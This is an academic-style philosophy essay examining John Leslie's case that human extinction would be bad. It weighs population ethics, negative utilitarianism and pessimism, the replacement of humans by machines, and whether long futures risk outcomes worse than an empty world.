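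Frick's answer rests on the idea that well-being is valuable on condition that somebody exists to have it. Narveson's comparison with promises shows why this is attractive. Knowing that you would break a promise is a reason not to make it, but knowing that you would keep it is no reason to make it. If happiness is like a kept promise, both halves of the asymmetry follow. Leslie has to reject the comparison, and he has some grounds for doing so. A universe containing only a contented dinosaur does seem better than no universe, while it is hard to see what would be good about one containing only kept promises that benefited nobody. Someone who doesn't share that reaction will probably side with Frick, and Leslie has no further argument to persuade them.

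Frick still thinks we have moral reasons to prevent extinction. He holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake and that the right response to such value is to preserve it, much as we might want to preserve a species or a language without wanting it to have as many members or speakers as possible. This has the advantage of explaining why extinction matters without implying that couples should have more children. But the number of people matters much less on this view. A small human population that lasted would keep humanity going, and Frick's argument gives no reason to regret that trillions of others never lived. He also leaves open how strong the reasons for preserving humanity are. Leslie could accept Frick's reason in addition to his own.

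### Does Leslie need the total view?

The total view directly supports Leslie's position, but it also leads to the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people at a welfare of 100 have a total welfare of one trillion. Two trillion people at a welfare of 1 have twice that, so on the total view the second outcome is better. Parfit, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, asks us to imagine these lives as painless but drab.

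Leslie can say that extinction would be bad without accepting this, because he is comparing good lives with no lives, not a few splendid lives with many drab ones. One alternative is a critical-level view, which values each life by how far its welfare is above or below some threshold. With a threshold of 3, a billion people at 10 are worth 7 billion and two billion are worth 14 billion, so the extra people are still a gain. Each life at 1 counts as −2, so no number of drab lives can outweigh the splendid ones. The drawback is that adding people who are glad to be alive can make the world worse. Whether extinction would be bad also depends on where the threshold lies. Broome, who defends such a view, says he doesn't know where it lies, so he doesn't conclude that extinction would be bad, although he leans that way.

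Leslie could also suppose that each extra good life adds less value than the last, with the total approaching a limit. Extinction would still be a loss on this view, but it might be a small one, because tens of billions of people have already been born and we might be close to the limit. So Leslie can show that extinction would be bad without the total view, but he needs something close to it to show that losing five thousand trillion lives would be thousands of times worse than losing a trillion.

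### Must the future lives be human?

None of this requires the future people to be human. In 1999 Leslie listed "computers replacing humans entirely" among the threats to humankind. He doubted whether computers would be conscious. But if they were conscious, and happier than we are, his own premises would seem to favour them.

Shiller draws roughly that conclusion in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), which cites Leslie's 1989 paper. Shiller argues that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a significantly better world if we can do so with comparatively small sacrifice. We may soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits we choose, so replacing our species with something better might be one way to do this.

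Leslie's doubt about whether machines would be conscious does not by itself rule out replacing humans with them. If machines could have a hundred times as many good lives as the humans they replaced, then on the total view even a one-in-ten chance that they were conscious would make replacement the better bet. The doubt is a better reason for delay, since humans could hand over to machines later, once they knew more, but could not easily come back if the machines turned out to feel nothing. Leslie could also object that machines need not replace humans, since a galaxy has room for both. Adding happy machines to a human future would be better than replacement, unless the humans were using resources that could support more or happier machines.

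Frick can object more directly to a galaxy full of happy machines, because on his view the loss of humanity would still matter. Leslie valued lives regardless of species, so he can't object on that ground unless he adds something like Frick's reason to his own.

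## Would an empty world be better because nobody suffers in it?

The other group that Leslie opposed in *Why Not Let Life Become Extinct?* can give merely possible people as much moral weight as he did. They prefer an empty world because, in his words, "living can be nasty". They can reach that conclusion either through negative utilitarianism, a claim about how heavily suffering weighs against happiness, or through pessimism, a claim about how much suffering there is. Leslie included both in his list of risks from philosophy, as reproduced in Times Higher Education.

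Suppose ten billion people are still to be born. In a pleasant future, each has 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. In a grim future, each has 50 of happiness and 60 of suffering.

| Future | Total if both count equally | Total if only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | +990 billion | −10 billion |
| Grim | −100 billion | −600 billion |
| Empty | 0 | 0 |

A negative utilitarian prefers the empty world even to the pleasant future, although everyone in that future would be glad to be alive. A pessimist may weigh happiness and suffering exactly as Leslie does and prefer the empty world only because he expects the grim future. Evidence that people's lives are going well might change the pessimist's mind, but it wouldn't change a strict negative utilitarian's unless suffering disappeared altogether.

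### How much suffering weighs

Leslie traced negative utilitarianism to two notes in Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. Popper wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure" and that we should aim for the least avoidable suffering for all. Mogensen writes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Popper later disowned the negative utilitarian reading of these remarks.

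The strict version counts only suffering. A slightly softer version uses happiness to break ties between outcomes with equal suffering. A much softer one counts both but gives suffering extra weight, and need not favour extinction. For the empty world to be better than the pleasant future, a unit of suffering would have to matter more than 100 times as much as a unit of happiness. Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, examined several ways of giving pain priority over pleasure and found none satisfactory. He thought two versions based on people's preferences were more promising, but they were not fundamentally different from ordinary utilitarianism.

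Leslie's example of a dinosaur basking in the sun suggests a reply to the strict version. If the dinosaur has a slight itch, a strict negative utilitarian has to say that it would have been better if the dinosaur had never existed. The tie-breaking version gives the same answer, because it ranks avoiding the itch above the pleasure of basking, however long the basking lasts. Leslie could also return to his example of the scientists who can annihilate everything. On the strict view, they would improve matters by doing so even if the only suffering left in the universe were one mild headache.

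Some philosophers think so. Christoph Fehige says that "nothing can be better than an empty world". Knutsson (2017) explains why someone might agree, as he doesn't think positive well-being exists. He might call a visit to a spa pleasant, but he would mean only that it had fewer discomforts than usual. At what people call the high points of life, he has mainly felt relief.

If Knutsson is right, the extinction argument fails at its first step, because no life has the kind of value Leslie had in mind, and the dinosaur was at best free from discomfort. Leslie could point out that many people report something better than relief. Knutsson replies that these people needn't be mistaken, since we can choose how to label an experience. But this seems to weaken his case. If one person calls an afternoon in the sun positive and another calls it merely untroubled, their choice of words can't settle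 whether a world containing that afternoon is better than nothing. Knutsson admits he is unsure what more anyone can say at this point, and Leslie has no proof either.

### The world destruction argument

The usual objection to negative utilitarianism is that it would make killing everybody right. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this in 1955 against his own view that some evils are too bad for any good to counterbalance. Three years later R. N. Smart imagined a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would suffer at least a little if they went on living, so using the weapon would reduce human suffering. Mogensen points out that Smart's argument leaves out other animals. With humans gone there might be more wild animals, and more suffering among them, so the weapon would have to kill every creature that can suffer.

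Many philosophers consider the objection decisive. Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, says that mainstream philosophers treat the view as a non-starter.

Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally, has a similar problem. Suppose someone could painlessly kill the ten billion people in the pleasant future, who have a surplus of 99 units each, and replace them with ten billion beings who have a surplus of 100 each. The total would rise from 990 billion to a trillion, so a traditional utilitarian would have to approve. Knutsson finds this worse than what negative utilitarianism implies. Most of us accept some killing that prevents harm, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to attack a crowd, but hardly anyone thinks we may kill people to make room for happier ones.

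Utilitarians of either kind can say that such a massacre would never be the best option in practice, or that decent people should train themselves never to consider it. Knutsson argues that these replies work about equally well for both.

He seems to be right, at least about two theories on which we should always bring about the best outcome. Leslie can condemn both massacres because he separates what is good from what anyone has a duty to do. But his opponents can make the same separation, believing that an empty world would be better and also that nobody may kill to bring it about. Moya, in *Human Extinction in the Pessimist Tradition*, says that philosophical pessimists want humanity to disappear only voluntarily and without violence. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, bases a new version of negative utilitarianism on needs in order to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

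The world destruction argument therefore doesn't help Leslie where he most needs it, when people become unwilling to rear children. Nobody kills anyone in that case, so to show that it would be a loss, Leslie has to rely on the happiness that would be missing.

### How much suffering there is

Schopenhauer wrote that "life is a business that does not cover its costs", which sounds like a forecast of the grim future. He thought that people are always striving for something and that pleasure is only a brief relief from suffering. But Janaway (2025), in *Schopenhauer and anti-natalism*, quotes a passage in which Schopenhauer says that the world's non-existence would be preferable even if it contained a hundred times less evil. If the suffering in the grim future fell from 60 units to 0.6, each life would have a surplus of 49.4, for a total of +494 billion, and Schopenhauer would still have preferred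 that the world not exist. So he was making a claim about the weight of suffering as well as its amount, and Leslie would need both of his replies. Simmons, in *Schopenhauer's Pessimism*, offers another reading, in which the case for pessimism rests on defects in the structure of life as a whole.

Schopenhauer may be less of a danger to the species than Leslie's list suggests. He thought it would be morally ideal if everyone stopped reproducing, but Janaway points out that he recognised no general duty to stop, because he thought we have only the duties we agree to take on. He also thought that suffering could lead people to give up willing altogether, a state he came close to calling the highest good, and that every new person has a chance of reaching it.

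A pessimist who relies on the amount of suffering needs evidence about how lives go. The South African philosopher David Benatar argues that human life is much worse than most people think, because psychological biases make us overrate it. If he is right, Leslie can't simply cite the many people who say they are happy. Knutsson adds animals, quoting two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged hens −8 and −7. For chickens raised for meat, one expert said 3 and the other −8, and such a large disagreement is a reason to distrust anyone's total for the whole planet. Leslie valued lives whatever the species, so he has to count the hens, and his best answer is that people could stop keeping them in cages without dying out.

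Leslie remarks that philosophers treat the world's misery as evidence against a good creator (*The End of the World*, 1998 edition, p. 172, quoted by Knutsson). Doubting God for this reason requires much less than pessimism, so the remark doesn't show that many philosophers are pessimists. Even the pleasant future contains ten billion units of suffering that an all-powerful God could perhaps have prevented. That suffering might be a reason to doubt that such a God exists without being a reason to wish that nobody lived in that future. Hume's sceptic Philo, the best-known doubter of this kind, said only that nobody could ever add up and compare all the pains and pleasures.

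Leslie complained on page 184 that scores of philosophers see no moral need to keep humanity going. They are probably a mixed group too. Some think life is bad and others, like Philo, think we can't tell, while still others don't count merely possible people.

Leslie could also reply that life can change. In a passage Knutsson quotes, Derek Parfit says that the ancient pessimists might reasonably have assumed that human life would always be much the same, but that nobody should have assumed this after the discovery of anaesthetics. A terrible past also gives us no reason to end human history. If history so far had a total of −2 trillion, adding the pleasant future would raise it to −1.01 trillion. History as a whole would still have been bad, but ending it now would leave the total lower. Leslie's fourth step, that future lives would be good on balance, depends only on what comes next.

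### Suffering that nothing can make up for

One can count happiness, expect most future lives to be good and still prefer an empty world, if some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness elsewhere makes up for it. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that this view follows from two claims that many people find plausible:

1. Some number of tortured lives, say ten, would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
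2. However many good lives we add to the world, we make it worse if we also add enough lives that are not worth living, even if they are only slightly bad.

Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad ones. Then ten would be no worse than ten million, which contradicts claim 1. So a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. By claim 2, enough slightly bad lives would outweigh the good lives in any future. One tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives together, so it would outweigh the good lives too.

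The proof also assumes that we can always rank two populations, that the rankings are consistent with each other, and that people who are the same in both make no difference to the ranking. Even without the first assumption, there would still be some number of tortured lives that no amount of happiness could make up for, though that number might be more than one.

Since a long human future will almost certainly include some people whose lives are torture, this looks like a case for extinction. It is an objection to Leslie's fourth step, and it applies even if nearly everyone is happy. Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion. He thinks the argument might not favour extinction anyway, because the threshold could be so low that we can't be sure anyone will ever fall below it.

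Leslie could reject claim 1. If value adds up across lives, and a tortured life is worth −1,000 and a slightly bad one −1, then ten tortured lives total −10,000, and 10,001 slightly bad lives are worse. This is the negative counterpart of the repugnant conclusion, and the philosopher Tim Mulgan finds it at least as repugnant as the original. Leslie probably has to accept it, because his claim about the scale of the loss depends on value adding up in roughly this way.

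Some people find the threshold plausible because of Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in misery. Readers tend to sympathise with the citizens who walk away, and Mogensen thinks they do so because of what the city does to the child. When he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, he no longer feels that people should give up all that happiness to rescue her. Leslie could respond to the story in the same way.

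Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, asks readers to imagine living through every pain and pleasure still to come, and says that he would rather not do so. He gives a fuller argument in *Pessimism about the Future*, where an asteroid is about to destroy all sentient life instantly and permanently. Crisp suggests that an hour of torture by electric shock may be so bad that no amount of pleasure, knowledge, friendship or art could outweigh it. He claims only that this view is as reasonable as its opposite, and concludes that it is not unreasonable to think the asteroid should hit.

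An obvious difficulty is that we can imagine a series of hours, each very slightly more painful than the last, running from a sore fingernail to torture. If happiness could make up for the first hour but not the last, then a tiny increase in pain somewhere in the series must make the difference. Crisp compares this to baldness, since we know that some people are bald without knowing which hair made them so. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because the value of the entire future could depend on that tiny increase in pain, whereas little depends on any one hair.

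Crisp is more persuasive when he argues that most of us know little about agony. Few philosophers have been tortured, and even people who have been in agony may be unable to recall it properly. The writer Harriet Martineau, who had a painful tumour, said that her past pains were "annihilated" and that she could remember only that they had happened. Leslie could answer that people in agony are just as badly placed to judge how good a good life is. Crisp also allows that some goods might be great enough to outweigh any evil, and he thinks optimism based on them would be no less reasonable than his pessimism.

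Leslie can therefore accept what Crisp says and still believe that extinction would be a great evil. But if Crisp is right, Leslie would have to concede to von Wright that doubts about humanity's survival are not scandalous. Von Wright was defending people who are unsure, without denying that the future would be good on balance.

### Futures worse than emptiness

Leslie could tell those who are unsure that doubt is a reason to carry on for now, since humanity can die out later but can't come back from extinction. Parfit said, similarly, that if the near future will be worth living through, we can leave the rest to our descendants, and that even if our children's lives turn out badly, they might choose to bear them for the sake of a good future.

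Knutsson objects that many children will die horribly before they are old enough to choose anything. He adds that people who oppose having children can't expect their descendants to share their view, because they will have few descendants. His main objection is that the longer humanity lasts, the more chances there are for a worldwide tyranny or an unstoppable artificial intelligence to bring about something far worse than an empty world. He concludes that we should work on making the future less bad rather than on ensuring that humanity survives.

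Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, raises the hardest of these objections for Leslie, because it doesn't require any unusual view about suffering. Anyone who tries to secure a long and happy future also makes a long and miserable one more likely, and Leslie's long list of dangers doesn't include such a future. Leslie gives us a 70 per cent chance of surviving the next five centuries. If one in ten of the futures in which we survive is miserable, raising that chance to 80 per cent would make a happy future 9 percentage points more likely and a miserable one 1 point more likely. If every percentage point counts equally, the effort would be worthwhile unless the miserable futures were more than nine times as bad as the happy ones were good.

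Leslie could say they probably wouldn't be, since if we can imagine futures far worse than emptiness, we can also imagine futures far better than the pleasant one. He could also say we should try to change the one in ten. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, warns that measures against one kind of disaster can make another more likely, but some, such as preventing a nuclear war, might well make both less likely. Neither answer would satisfy someone who thinks an hour of torture outweighs any amount of happiness. For that person, the extra percentage point of misery counts for more than the other nine, however good the happy futures would be.
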